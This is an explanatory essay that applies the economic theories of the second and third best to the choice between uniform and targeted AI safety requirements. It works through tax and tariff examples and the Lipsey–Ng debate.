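# Uniform or targeted AI safety requirements when it is unknown which capabilities worsen which hazards

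## What the regulator does not know

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) partly to keep advanced systems from causing serious harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the making of a dangerous pathogen. They can do this in two broad ways. They can require the same safety measures for every advanced system, such as testing before release, protection against theft and accident reporting. Or they can restrict particular capabilities that seem to contribute to a particular harm, such as writing code that breaks into computers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law.

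A regulator who knew which abilities make which harms worse could simply restrict those abilities and leave the rest alone. Often nobody knows, and restricting the wrong ability can do more damage than having no restriction. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s, mostly for taxes and tariffs.

### Capabilities and hazards

A *capability* is something an AI system can do, such as planning laboratory work or writing exploit code (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software). A *hazard* is a route to serious harm, such as an attack on infrastructure. A capability is a *complement* of a hazard if its spread makes the hazard worse, and a *substitute* if its spread makes the hazard smaller. The terms come from economics, where complements are goods people use together and substitutes are goods that can replace each other. Their use here is a little looser because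 a hazard is not a good.

Many break-ins to company networks start with phishing, a fake message that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The ability to write thousands of convincing fake messages is a complement of that hazard, and the ability to spot them before an employee opens them is a substitute. Curl and Rozenshtein describe AI systems doing both.

It is harder to tell whether the ability to find software flaws worsens a hazard. Attackers can use a flaw to break in, unless defenders find and repair it first. Whether break-ins become more or less common as this ability spreads depends on who has the tool, how quickly defenders repair what they find, and what attackers would have used otherwise. A regulator cannot learn these things by examining the capability alone. Similarly, Curl and Rozenshtein note that detailed knowledge of virology could help with a bioweapon or a vaccine,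 depending on who is asking and why.

The regulator lacks information about both the AI systems and how their capabilities affect hazards. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) starts from the fact that AI companies typically keep their training data, model designs and training methods private, so a regulator may have to judge compliance only from how a system behaves. Disclosure rules and inspections can help with that. But the company may know as little as the regulator about how a capability affects a hazard, in which case access to its files would not settle the question. For example, a developer can measure how well its model finds software flaws without knowing whether the world's networks will be safer a year after release.

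### Three meanings of "uniform"

People who favour "uniform" safety rules can mean three different things, and an argument for one of them need not support the others.

A uniform requirement may mean that one formula applies to everybody. Suppose the government charges for the harm that each AI system directly causes, so that ten times the harm brings ten times the charge. Pollution taxes work like this. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom Lipsey quotes in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), holds that governments should tax heavy polluters even without knowing anything about how pollution interacts with other faults in the economy. His argument supports using one formula for all polluters, who would still pay different amounts depending on the harm they cause.

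People who call for uniform requirements may mean the *same level*, where every developer runs the same tests and meets the same security standard, whether its system helps with homework or designs proteins. Or they may mean the *same scope*, where no developer is exempt. A law can have one without the other, since it can cover every developer in the country but set different requirements for each, or cover only five companies and set the same requirements for all of them.

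The charge for direct harm is uniform only in that the same rule applies in every case. It also misses any effect a capability has on what attackers do with other systems, even when that is its main effect.

A *uniform requirement* imposes the same safety duty on every system or developer in its scope, whatever the capability. A *targeted restriction* limits a particular capability, use or user because of a particular hazard.

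### The theory of the second best

A *first-best rule* is the rule that would be right for one activity if everything else were already as it should be. In a simple market economy, for instance, the first-best rule is to price a good at the cost of making one more unit. Until the middle of the twentieth century, many economists assumed that a government could improve matters by applying the first-best rule wherever it could and ignoring the activities it could not control.

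In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot hold, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a cook who plans a chocolate cake and discovers that there is no chocolate. Following the rest of the recipe gives a poor result, and the cook does better to choose a different dessert.

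Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* gives a numerical example. An economy has three goods, X, Y and Z, which consumers value equally. Y carries a 10 per cent tax that the government cannot remove, and X is untaxed. If Y were untaxed too, the best tax on Z would be zero. But the tax on Y pushes people towards X and Z, so they buy too much Z relative to Y. A modest tax on Z shifts some of that spending back, and the best rate is 4.8 per cent. In this model, abolishing any existing tax on Z below 9.8 per cent lowers welfare, so a reformer who abolished an 8 per cent tax because it was a distortion would make consumers worse off.

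The algebra is short. If the government hands the tax revenue back to consumers, the best tax on Z satisfies

$$1 + t_Z = \frac{2}{1 + 1/(1 + t_Y)},$$

which for $t_Y = 0.10$ gives 1.048. The gain over a zero tax is tiny, worth about as much as a 0.02 per cent increase in the economy's resources. What the example establishes is the direction of the change. Nothing in it suggests that second-best corrections are always large.

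Lipsey later described the theorem as a purely negative result, showing that first-best rules should not guide piecemeal policy. He denies that it requires a government to do nothing until it has worked out the best policies for the whole economy. He also insists that the theorem is not specific to markets, since it holds for the maximisation of any objective, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that it is relevant even to choosing abstract moral principles. In environmental policy, which is closer to AI safety, a speaker in the World Resources Institute's *Pollution Taxes in a Second-Best World* (2003) told officials that advice developed for pollution in isolation often needs significant changes when other distortions are present.

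So the theorem should apply to a regulator trying to reduce harm from AI, though this is an inference, since the economists above were not writing about AI. The fault that the regulator cannot remove might be that some systems are outside its control. Curl and Rozenshtein list foreign adversaries and anonymous bad actors among those whom ordinary enforcement rarely reaches. They also warn that where new providers can enter easily, rules that bind only established companies may shift activity to less scrupulous providers.

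In a hypothetical example, 100 users each make one risky request a day to a regulated AI assistant, and each answer does one unit of harm on average. A strict safeguard would halve the harm per request. If no other assistant existed, total harm would fall from 100 to 50, and the regulator would be right to require the safeguard. But if an assistant abroad without safeguards does three units of harm per request, and the strict safeguard drives 30 users to switch to it, total harm rises to 125 (70 × 0.5 + 30 × 3). A milder safeguard that cuts harm per request by a fifth and drives away only five users leaves total harm at 91 (95 × 0.8 + 5 × 3), which is better than either the strict safeguard or none.

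The strict safeguard would have reduced harm if fewer than 20 of the 100 users had left. The right setting therefore depends on how many users leave, a quantity the first-best rule does not include. The example is not an argument against strict safeguards in general.

The party beyond a regulator's reach may be an ordinary domestic company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist firm that adapts the system to one field. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or for both. If it sets a weak minimum for the specialist alone, the finished product can end up less safe than with no regulation at all. The binding minimum lets the general-purpose developer cut its own safety spending in a way it could not without regulation, presumably because the specialist now has to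 make up the difference. The effect holds across a wide range of assumptions, provided that the developer would have spent something on safety without the rule and that the specialist still gains from taking part. The model is theoretical and uses no data from real firms, but it is a clear example of the second-best problem in AI, in which a rule that leaves one party uncovered can make the outcome worse by imposing a requirement on the others.

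### The Corlett–Hague rule

Knowing that the first-best rule can mislead is of limited use to a regulator that must soon set a safety requirement, because it also needs to know whether to be stricter or looser than the rule. In many second-best problems, that depends on whether the relevant activities are complements or substitutes.

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, retells his own contribution to the 1956 article, which already had this form. A small country makes good X and imports Y and Z. It has a fixed tariff on Z, so its people buy too much X and too little Z. This distortion is the same in every case, but the best policy on Y depends on what people use Y with. If they use it with X, the tariff on Y should be higher than the one on Z, because a higher price for Y discourages purchases of X. If they use it with Z, the government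 should subsidise Y to draw people back towards Z. If Y is a substitute for both, the best tariff lies somewhere between zero and the tariff on Z.

W. J. Corlett and D. C. Hague had found the best-known rule of this kind three years earlier, in 1953. They considered a government that can tax goods but not leisure. Taxes on goods make work less rewarding, so people take more free time. Corlett and Hague started from a uniform tax on all goods and looked for small changes that would do better while raising the same revenue. As *A note on Ramsey and Corlett-Hague rules* summarises the result, the government should raise the tax on goods that are relatively more complementary to leisure and lower it on the others. Golf clubs are a natural candidate for the higher rate, because the government cannot tax an afternoon on the golf course but can make it a little less attractive by taxing the clubs.

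The AI counterpart of leisure is a hazard that the regulator cannot restrict directly, such as break-ins by a foreign group running its own copy of a freely downloadable model. The regulator can still set requirements for the systems within its reach, and it should tighten them on capabilities that complement the hazard and relax them on capabilities that substitute for it.

The reasoning can be written down briefly. Let $r$ be the strictness of the requirement on one capability, and $B(r)$ the net benefit of that requirement, counting only what the regulated systems do directly. Let $A(r)$ be the amount of dangerous activity that the regulator cannot restrict, and $h$ the harm from each unit of it. Welfare is

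$$W(r) = B(r) - h\,A(r).$$

The first-best rule picks the $r$ at which $B'(r) = 0$. At that point

$$W'(r) = -h\,A'(r).$$

If a stricter requirement reduces the uncontrolled activity (a complement), $A'$ is negative and welfare is still rising, so the regulator should go further than the first-best rule. If a stricter requirement increases the activity (a substitute), the regulator should stop short of that rule. If the capability has no effect on the activity, the first-best rule stands. Lipsey concedes this exception for parts of an economy that do not affect each other, but says he knows of few if any demonstrated cases.

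A capability can be dangerous without being a complement to the uncontrolled activity. In the example of the two assistants, the regulated assistant did harm with every risky answer. But it also kept users away from something three times worse, so it counts as a substitute in the equation above. Even an accurate list of dangerous capabilities can therefore include substitutes as well as complements.

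The analogy with taxes is also imperfect because Corlett and Hague had a revenue target, so a higher tax on one good paid for a lower tax on another. A safety regulator has no such target, unless it is rationing something like a fixed number of inspectors. It can justify going easier on a substitute only on the grounds that the requirement slows down something protective. That reason seems sound where the protective effect is real. Curl and Rozenshtein reach a similar conclusion without using economics. They recommend that policymakers strengthen defences where possible, since restrictions on offensive capabilities are hard to enforce and can degrade useful ones. Lipsey's tariff example suggests that the same reasoning could even justify subsidies for defensive tools.

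All of this depends on the sign of $A'$. Suppose the regulator decides that flaw-finding is a complement of break-ins and restricts it. If attackers were relying on regulated systems, the restriction hurts them, and relaxing it would be a mistake. If they already have their own tools, the restriction mostly hurts defenders, flaws stay open longer, and break-ins increase, so the regulator should relax it. A regulator that acts on the wrong sign ends up further from the best setting than if it had not used Corlett and Hague's work at all.

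Tax economists have also had trouble determining signs, even with far better data. Kaplow (2010), in *Taxing Leisure Complements*, found that leading texts on taxation disagreed about which way taxes should depart from uniformity, more than half a century after Corlett and Hague's original result. He concluded that Corlett and Hague had been right and explained why the texts disagreed. Even a correct sign can lead to the wrong tax if some other relation matters more. *Optimal Taxation with Household Production* considers services that people could do for themselves at home, such as cleaning. A relatively low tax on these may be best even when they are complements to leisure, because a high tax leads people to do the work themselves. A regulator that correctly identified a capability as a complement of one hazard could make the same kind of error if the capability also protected against another.

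For many AI capabilities, the regulator may have no good reason to think that the capability is more likely to worsen a hazard than to reduce it. Ng calls this condition *informational poverty*, and he proposed his theory of the "third best" to address what a government should do in it.

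## The case for a uniform rule under ignorance

Ng argues in *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* (1977, reprinted in the *Pacific Economic Review* in 2017) that a government in informational poverty should follow the first-best rule and ignore the interactions it cannot work out. He claims only that the rule does best on average, given what the government knows. This is compatible with the theorem of the second best, which shows that following a first-best rule in one market can make things worse, because the rule may still turn out to be the wrong choice in a particular case.

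### Why guessing loses on average

The argument starts from Ng's "relation curve", here called the *welfare curve*. It plots welfare against how far the policy on one activity departs from its first-best rule. If everything else in the economy is as it should be, the curve peaks at a departure of zero. Ng assumes that the curve is concave, so each further step away from the peak reduces welfare by more than the one before.

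A tax on a single good shows why this might be reasonable. A small tax prevents only sales that buyers barely wanted, so little is lost. A larger tax also prevents sales that buyers valued well above the cost of making the good. Lipsey reports that Ng derives concavity for one market from the slopes of its demand and cost curves. Concavity holds whenever buyers will pay less for each further unit and the cost of making a unit does not fall even faster.

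Now suppose a fault appears elsewhere in the economy and the government cannot remove it. The peak of the welfare curve shifts left or right, and the government does not know which. Ng treats the two directions as equally likely. He also draws the two possible curves as mirror images, because the government does not know which way either might be lopsided.

At zero, the government stands partway down one of two hills. A step to the right takes it uphill if the peak has moved right and downhill if the peak has moved left. Each hill gets steeper away from its peak, so the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, and with equal odds the step loses on average. The same is true of a step to the left, so the best choice is to stay at zero.

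A simple formula makes the size of the loss visible. Let $t$ be the government's departure from the first-best rule and $\theta$ the best departure, which is $+d$ or $-d$ with equal chance. If welfare is $-(t-\theta)^2$, expected welfare is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(t-d)^2-\tfrac{1}{2}(t+d)^2=-(t^2+d^2).$$

The term $d^2$ is the loss from not knowing where the peak is, and no choice of $t$ reduces it. The term $t^2$ is the extra loss from guessing, which is zero only at $t=0$. With $d=10$, three possible choices of $t$ give these results.

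| Departure $t$ | Welfare if $\theta=+10$ | Welfare if $\theta=-10$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | −36 | −196 | −116 |
| 10 | 0 | −400 | −200 |

A government that moves by 4 gains 64 if it guesses right and loses 96 if it guesses wrong. One that makes the full correction will either eliminate the loss or quadruple it, with equal probability.

The result holds for any concave curve, provided that the two possibilities are mirror images. Lipsey notes that they need not be mirror images if the government is equally likely to step in either direction, because equal steps left and right on any concave curve produce a loss on average. This also holds from other starting points, which is the basis of his main objection to Ng.

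The argument requires concavity, which can fail when harm jumps at a threshold. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng (2017) agree that the theory is formally correct but disagree about whether it can justify a government adopting a first-best rule that it is not already following.

### How the best policy changes with information

Ng distinguishes three states, one of which is informational poverty. *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* quotes a strict definition of this state, in which the government does not know which way to depart from the first-best rule "even in some probabilistic sense". In that case, the government should keep to the rule.

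Under *informational scarcity*, the government can estimate the direction and rough size of the best departure from the first-best rule, but it can't be sure of them. It should then use what Ng calls a third-best policy, which departs from that rule as far as the evidence and the cost of administration justify. Under *informational abundance*, the government has perfect knowledge and administration costs almost nothing, so it can adopt the second-best policy. Ng and Lipsey agree that no government ever reaches this state.

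The example above can be extended to cover all three states. Let $p$ be the probability that the best departure is $+d$. The average value of $\theta$ is then $(2p-1)d$, and expected welfare is highest when $t$ equals that average. With $d=10$:

- At $p=0.5$ the best departure is 0 and the average loss is 100.
- At $p=0.6$ the best departure is 2 and the average loss is 96.
- At $p=0.9$ the best departure is 8 and the average loss is 36.
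- At $p=1$ the best departure is 10 and the loss disappears.

Weak evidence therefore justifies only a small departure from the uniform rule, and the gain from that departure is even smaller. If writing and enforcing a tailored rule costs more than 4 units, a regulator that is 60 per cent sure of the direction should keep the uniform rule. This is important to the practical case for uniform rules, because a regulator will rarely know nothing. A uniform rule can still be the best choice when the regulator knows a little, provided that acting on that knowledge is expensive.

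In one of his informal applications, Ng suggests that a public utility may come close to the third-best optimum by charging its average cost, although the textbook rule is to charge only the cost of one more unit. His reasoning is presumably that many other goods also sell for more than their own cost of one more unit, so a utility that followed the textbook rule would be too cheap relative to them.

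### When even the odds are unknown

Ng's definition of informational poverty excludes even probabilistic knowledge, but his proof gives the two directions equal probabilities. He could reply that equal probabilities are the natural starting point when there is no reason to favour either direction, but not everyone accepts that ignorance can be turned into probabilities in this way.

The economist W. C. Woo avoids the difficulty with a *maximin* rule, under which the government chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. According to *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, he too concludes that first-best rules are right under informational poverty. The same holds in the example, where the worst outcome of a departure $t$ is $-(|t|+d)^2$, which is least bad at $t=0$.

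But maximin favors a uniform requirement only if the possible mistakes are equally bad on both sides. Suppose the best departure from uniformity could lie anywhere from −5 to +20, with positive numbers meaning a stricter requirement, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best departure. Keeping the requirement uniform, a departure of zero, risks a loss of 400. A departure of 7.5, the midpoint of the range, limits the loss to about 156. Minimizing the average loss also gives 7.5 if the two ends are equally likely.

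The argument for a uniform rule therefore holds only if the regulator cannot tell whether a capability is a complement or a substitute and has no reason to think that one kind of mistake would be much worse. For a hazard such as an engineered pathogen, a regulator might well believe that failing to restrict a complement would do far more damage than restricting a substitute. In that case the same reasoning supports a requirement stricter than the first-best rule, even though the regulator does not know the sign of the interaction.

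A related argument applies when a regulator must divide a scarce resource. Suppose it has 12 inspectors, and one of four capabilities worsens a serious hazard, but nobody knows which. An uneven allocation leaves at least one capability with fewer than three inspectors, and in the worst case that capability is the dangerous one. A regulator following the maximin rule therefore assigns three inspectors to each.

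If the regulator thinks each capability is equally likely to be the dangerous one, the even split is also best on average, provided that each additional inspector achieves less than the last. Moving an inspector from one capability to another then loses more than it gains. This condition is concavity again, and the conclusion changes without it. If inspections find nothing unless six people work together, three inspectors per capability achieve nothing. The regulator would do better to assign six inspectors to each of two capabilities and accept an even chance of missing the dangerous one.

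### The case for uniform tax rates

Ignorance has long been an argument for uniform taxes. In *Uniformity Versus Selectivity in Indirect Taxation*, Stern (1990) counts at least five groups of arguments for taxing all goods at the same rate. One is that governments lack the information to set different rates.

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan reached this conclusion in their 1980 book *The Power to Tax*. In a sentence Lipsey quotes, they prefer uniform rates where "the complement-substitute relations are not known". A government that does not know which goods are complements to leisure cannot apply Corlett and Hague's rule, and if it guesses, it may put the higher rates on the wrong goods.

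Brennan and Buchanan also make a case for uniformity that does not depend on ignorance. In *The Taxation of Commodities*, a chapter of the same book, they accept the logic of Corlett and Hague's result but replace its assumption that governments are benevolent with the assumption that a government will raise as much revenue as the law allows. If such a government may set a separate rate for every good, it can charge each group of buyers whatever rate raises the most money, whereas a single rate forces it to compromise between groups.

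Suppose that people buy $12-t$ units of one good and $12-2t$ units of another when the tax on each unit is $t$. A government free to set two rates would choose 6 and 3 and collect 54. If it has to use the same rate for both, it can collect at most 48, at a rate of 4. Buyers who fear an overreaching government might prefer the single rate even if everybody knew exactly how the goods interact.

The argument applies only loosely to an AI regulator, which is not trying to maximise revenue. Still, a duty that every developer must meet gives officials less room to single out a company they dislike than a power to restrict whichever capabilities they consider dangerous.

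Brennan and Buchanan favour taxing goods at the same level, but they do not want the tax to cover everything. On their assumptions, a wider range of taxable goods gives the government more to exploit, so beyond some point they would rather keep the range narrow.

### Known harm and unknown interactions

Ng's theorem concerns what a government should do about interactions it does not understand. It does not justify ignoring harm that the government can see, so Ng would still tax heavy polluters. The tax might send customers to a dirtier competitor or shrink an industry that was already too small, but he would ignore these effects when setting the tax unless the government learned something about them. The Australian Productivity Commission took a similar view in a 2008 report on environmental policy that Lipsey cites, arguing that aiming for the first best in one area and ignoring distortions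 elsewhere would come "close to the mark".

Under the theorem, an AI regulator would set each requirement according to the harm that the regulated systems do directly. If the regulator had no idea whether restricting one capability would increase or reduce attacks by people using other systems, it would ignore that effect. Ng was writing about economies, so this application to AI is an inference.

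The theorem supports using the same formula to set every system's requirement, but the resulting requirements can differ. Suppose that, judged by direct harm alone, a homework assistant needs a requirement of strictness 2 and a system that designs proteins needs one of strictness 20. The regulator knows this but does not know how either system interacts with anything else. Under the welfare formula above, its best choice is to set the requirements at 2 and 20. If it imposes 11 on both, each is 9 away from its first-best setting, which adds 162 (81 + 81) to the average loss.

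A uniform level makes more sense if the regulator cannot tell the direct harms apart. Suppose it knows that one system needs a requirement of 2 and the other 20, but not which is which. Requiring 11 of both gives a loss of 162. Guessing gives a loss of 0 half the time and 648 the other half, or 324 on average. So the case for identical requirements rests on ignorance about direct harm, which differs from the ignorance in Ng's theorem. A regulator could easily have one without the other. For example, it might have good test results on what a malicious user can do with a system, but not know what that user would have done without it.

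The theorem does not call for equal effort everywhere either. Ng (2020), in *Effective altruism despite the second-best challenge*, applies it to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give. Like governments, they cannot correct every fault in the world, and correcting one affects the others. Ng concludes that they can at least raise expected welfare by concentrating on areas where things are seriously wrong, taking indirect effects into account where they have the information. A regulator that followed this advice would put most of its effort into the largest direct harms it knew of.

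Ng also uses the distinction between real and *pecuniary* side effects, which could help a regulator decide what indirect effects matter. A pecuniary effect works only through prices, so one party's loss is another's gain. If a safety requirement sends customers from one developer to an equally safe rival, most of the effect is pecuniary, and a regulator concerned with safety can largely ignore it. But if customers move to a system without safeguards, the extra harm is a real side effect.

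### Changing many policies at once

Ng's argument deals with one policy at a time, but a regulator of AI systems would often change many requirements together. Economists who study tariffs have worked out when a government can safely change many tariffs at once without knowing how the goods interact. Under one result, it can cut all tariffs in the same proportion. Under another, the *concertina rule*, it can cut the highest tariffs and leave the rest unchanged.

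Anderson and Neary (2004), in *Welfare vs. Market Access*, restate both for a small competitive economy that cannot influence world prices. It imports several goods under tariffs, and the other goods carry none. The model leaves out politics and the distribution of income. For a small change in tariffs, the change in welfare is proportional to

$$-T^{\mathsf T}S\,\Delta T,$$

where $T$ is the list of tariff rates as shares of domestic prices, $\Delta T$ is the list of changes, and $S$ is a table showing how purchases of each import respond to the price of every other. If the government cuts every tariff by the same small fraction $\alpha$, then $\Delta T=-\alpha T$ and the change in welfare is proportional to

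$$\alpha\,T^{\mathsf T}S\,T.$$

This is always positive because the model assumes that $S$ is *positive definite*, meaning that $T^{\mathsf T}ST$ is above zero unless every tariff is zero. Individual entries in the table can have either sign. The government therefore needs only the power to cut all the tariffs together, and does not need to know which goods are complements and which are substitutes.

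The concertina rule requires more knowledge. It holds if the good with the highest tariff is a net substitute for all the others, meaning a substitute when the effect of people becoming richer or poorer is set aside. Anderson and Neary consider the conditions usually attached to the rule implausibly strong.

A country can lose by cutting its highest tariff. Suppose that good A has a tariff of 40 per cent and good B a tariff of 30 per cent, and that each sells for 1 at home. The country can buy A abroad for 0.6 and B for 0.7, so it gains 0.4 from each extra unit of A that people buy and loses 0.3 from each unit of B that they stop buying. If a lower tariff on A leads them to buy one more unit of A and one fewer of B, the country gains 0.1. But if they use A together with an untaxed good, they may give up 1.5 units of B to pay for both, and the country then loses 0.05 (0.4 − 0.45).

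Cutting both tariffs in proportion still raises welfare. For example, if purchases of B respond three times as strongly to B's own price as purchases of A do to A's, the cut reduces purchases of A slightly but increases purchases of B by more than enough to compensate.

In AI regulation, the counterpart of a tariff would be the gap between how safe a system is and how safe it ought to be. If the analogy holds, which is again an inference, requiring every developer to close the same fraction of its gap would reduce total harm even if nobody knew which systems users would switch to. Acting only against the most harmful system is riskier. Suppose that system does 5 units of harm per request and the alternatives do 2. Restricting it reduces harm if each request it loses becomes a single request to an alternative. But if the alternatives are less capable and users need three attempts to get the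 same result, the harm rises from 5 to 6.

Both forms of the argument can fail when one of the gaps cannot be changed. In the tariff example, if the tariff on B has to stay at 30 per cent, a "proportional" cut changes only the tariff on A, and welfare falls. Lipsey's example of the 8 per cent tax also depended on the government being unable to change a 10 per cent tax on another good. For AI, the fixed gap could belong to a foreign developer or to a model that anyone can download. The theorem on proportional cuts therefore supports wide scope, perhaps through agreements between countries, more than it supports a uniform requirement that one government imposes on the systems it can regulate.

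The concertina rule recommends cutting the highest tariff because that removes the largest distortion. The cut also brings rates closer together, so the rule is easy to mistake for an argument that all rates should be equal, but it doesn't support raising the lower tariffs to match.

Anderson and Neary define a weighted average and a weighted variance of tariffs, and prove that increasing the variance without changing the average always lowers welfare. They also show that moving all tariffs part of the way towards a common rate raises welfare, provided the common rate is no further from zero than the weighted average. They present this as the first formal justification for the World Bank's advice to make tariffs less uneven.

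Anderson and Neary cite estimates that American tariffs averaged about 4 per cent, but that a uniform tariff would have had to be about 15 per cent to do as much damage. The damage from a distortion grows faster than the distortion itself, so a few very high tariffs do more harm than many moderate ones with the same average. Ng's theorem rests on similar reasoning.

A government in informational poverty would still struggle to use the result, because the weights depend on how the goods interact. In the example of A and B, if B's purchases respond three times as strongly to its own price, the weighted average is only 25 per cent, below either tariff. Lowering the higher tariff towards 30 per cent and leaving the other alone would look cautious but would reduce welfare. Zero is the only common rate that is safe whatever the interactions, and moving both tariffs towards zero is again a proportional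 cut.

The case for a uniform rule also depends on the regulator's goal. Anderson and Neary find that more even tariffs improve the importing country's welfare but tend to reduce its import volume, which is what foreign exporters care about. Similarly, a safety regulator that evened out its requirements to reduce total harm could make less progress on another goal, such as wide access to useful systems.

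Safety requirements also differ from tariffs because AI systems that differ in direct harm have no common best requirement. In the tariff model, the best rate is zero for every good, so equal tariffs are also equal departures from the first-best rule. If the homework assistant needs a requirement of 2 and has 1, and the protein designer needs 20 and has 10, each has half the requirement it needs. Under the theorem on proportional cuts, the regulator would close both gaps at the same rate, adding ten times as much to the protein designer's requirement as to the homework assistant's.

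## The objection that ignorance favours no general rule

Ng assumes that the government starts from an economy in which every first-best rule holds, and that a fault then appears. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, objects that no real government is in this position. Actual economies contain many faults at once, so the tax or regulation under review will rarely start at its first-best setting.

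The argument from concavity works equally well from any other setting. Suppose a tax stands at 7, its first-best setting is 0, and the government thinks the best setting is equally likely to be 3 or 11. If welfare falls with the square of the distance from the best setting, the present loss is 16 either way. Moving the tax by 1 reduces the loss by 7, to 9, if the direction is right, but increases it by 9, to 25, if the direction is wrong. On average the government does better to leave the tax at 7.

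Lipsey concludes that Ng's argument supports the status quo, whatever that is, rather than first-best rules. He admits that he missed this when he criticised Ng in 2007.

### What removing a tax can cost

To show the damage that Ng's advice could do, Lipsey uses an earlier version of his three-good example, in which Y carries a tax that the government cannot remove and the government chooses the tax on Z. All three goods cost the same to make, and consumers' welfare is

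$$U = aX^{\alpha} + bY^{\alpha} + cZ^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. When consumers value the three goods equally, Lipsey's results are as follows.

| Fixed tax on Y | Best tax on Z | Abolishing Z's tax lowers welfare if it is below | Welfare curve stops being concave at a Z tax of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 94.1% |
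| 100% | 26.1% | 61% | 134.9% |

So a reformer who abolished a 50 per cent tax on Z, in an economy with a 100 per cent tax on Y, would make consumers worse off. The thresholds barely change if Z matters much less to consumers than X and Y do. (The figures for the 10 per cent tax differ slightly from those in Lipsey's later example because that one multiplies the three goods together instead of adding them.)

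Lipsey warns that following Ng's advice "can be seriously harmful", but he gives only the thresholds and not the size of the losses, which can be calculated from his equations. With $\alpha$ equal to one third, which reproduces his published figures, consumers lose at most the equivalent of about 0.03 per cent of the economy's resources when a tax on Z is abolished and Y is taxed at 10 per cent. If Y is taxed at 100 per cent, they lose at most about 0.9 per cent. A loss of nearly one per cent is serious, but it requires a 100 per cent tax on one of only three goods.

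The model also contains no complements. Consumers can replace any good with any other equally easily, so a tax on Y always makes some tax on Z desirable. A government that knew this would know which way to depart from the first-best rule, so it would not be in informational poverty. If Z were a strong enough complement of Y, it would be best to subsidise Z, and abolishing a tax on Z would help. The example therefore counts more against economists who recommend first-best rules even when they know the direction of the best departure. Lipsey criticises these economists too, and he describes his cases as highly restrictive.

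### The shape of the welfare curve

Lipsey's other objection is that the welfare curve cannot be concave everywhere. If it were, a high enough tax on peanuts would reduce the community's welfare to zero. In reality, once the tax was so high that nobody bought peanuts, raising it further would change nothing, so the curve must level out somewhere.

Where the curve is levelling out, the result is reversed, and a random step raises welfare on average. Suppose that welfare is 52, 44 and 40 at three neighbouring tax rates, and that the government is at the middle one. A step towards the peak gains 8, while a step away from it loses only 4. If the government cannot tell which way the peak lies, it does better on average to pick a direction at random than to stay where it is. If it also doesn't know whether it is on the concave part of the curve or the levelling part, it cannot say whether a small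 change would help or hurt on average, so it has no general reason even to keep the status quo.

In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey falls back on the more practical argument that officials should leave such markets alone and spend their limited time and money where they have some idea which way to move.

It is unclear how much the objection matters in practice. In Lipsey's own model the curve stays concave until the tax on Z reaches 94 per cent, or about 106 per cent in the later version. Lipsey concedes that rates this high are of little practical interest. He thinks the curve might change shape several times if there were many goods and many faults, but he leaves that case open.

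### Replies from Woo and Ng

Woo accepts that the curve may level out, but thinks this is a problem only when the fault elsewhere is large. A small fault moves the peak only a little, so the first-best setting remains near the top, where the curve is concave. A large fault may move the curve so far that the first-best setting ends up on the levelling part. Woo suggests that a government without precise information can treat concavity as the average case. In *The Way We Teach Public Economics* (2017), he uses the theory of the third best to defend undergraduate courses that teach mostly first-best policy. He argues that this approach makes sense when policymakers lack information and either the distortion they have overlooked is not large or they are cautious about intervening.

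Lipsey grants the point for one small fault in an otherwise perfect economy. But real economies have many faults, some of them large. A government that is not already at the first-best setting can reach it only by a jump, which may be far bigger than the small steps that Ng and Woo analyse. Whether the jump raises welfare depends on the height of the welfare curve at the present setting and at the first-best one. Lipsey adds that the closer the present setting is to the first-best one, the more likely the jump is to lower welfare.

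Ng's reply, *Theory of third best* (2017), maintains that the theories of the second and the third best are both valid if properly interpreted. Lipsey quotes several of its arguments. Ng says that if governments should keep any status quo, economics is useless for public policy. He also denies that his reasoning can start from anywhere, since an arbitrary starting point may not lie at a peak or on a concave stretch of the curve. His example is a factory that does $N of damage with its smoke and pays a tax of less than $N. Ng would raise the tax to $N without waiting to learn about the interactions.

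In response, *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* distinguishes two meanings of informational poverty:

- A government may not know how faults elsewhere affect the case for *departing from the first-best rule*. This is Ng's definition. Lipsey considers it irrelevant to real decisions because it presupposes that the government is already following the rule.
- A government may not know how faults elsewhere affect the case for *changing its present policy*, whatever that is. Lipsey thinks this describes many real markets, and here he would leave the policy alone.

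He says the smoke example fits neither definition, because everybody knows that the smoke does harm and that the tax should rise. It would count as informational poverty only if nobody could tell whether the smoke did more harm than good. He also denies that his view makes economics useless, since he would keep the status quo only where the government has no idea which way to change it.

Lipsey's answer about the smoke seems to concede most of what Ng needs. Ng's government also knows that the smoke does harm, but it doesn't know how a higher tax would affect everything else. If knowing the direct harm is enough to decide which way the tax should move, despite complete ignorance of the interactions, then the government has a reason to move towards the first-best rule whatever the current tax is. Lipsey's objection still holds where the government doesn't know the direct harm either, or has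 some reason to think that the interactions mostly push one way.

Lipsey and Ng did not settle the matter in their closing comments.

### Where the ignorance is centred

The welfare formula from the previous section makes the disagreement easier to see. Let $s$ be the present departure from the first-best rule, and let $\theta$ be the best departure, which the government does not know. Expected welfare at the present setting is

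$$-E[(s-\theta)^2] = -s^2 + 2sE[\theta] - E[\theta^2],$$

and at the first-best setting, where the departure is 0, it is $-E[\theta^2]$. Moving from $s$ to 0 therefore changes expected welfare by

$$s^2 - 2sE[\theta].$$

If $s$ is positive, the change is a gain when $E[\theta]$ is less than $s/2$, that is, when the expected best setting is nearer to 0 than to $s$. How uncertain the government is about $\theta$ makes no difference, because $E[\theta^2]$ appears on both sides and cancels.

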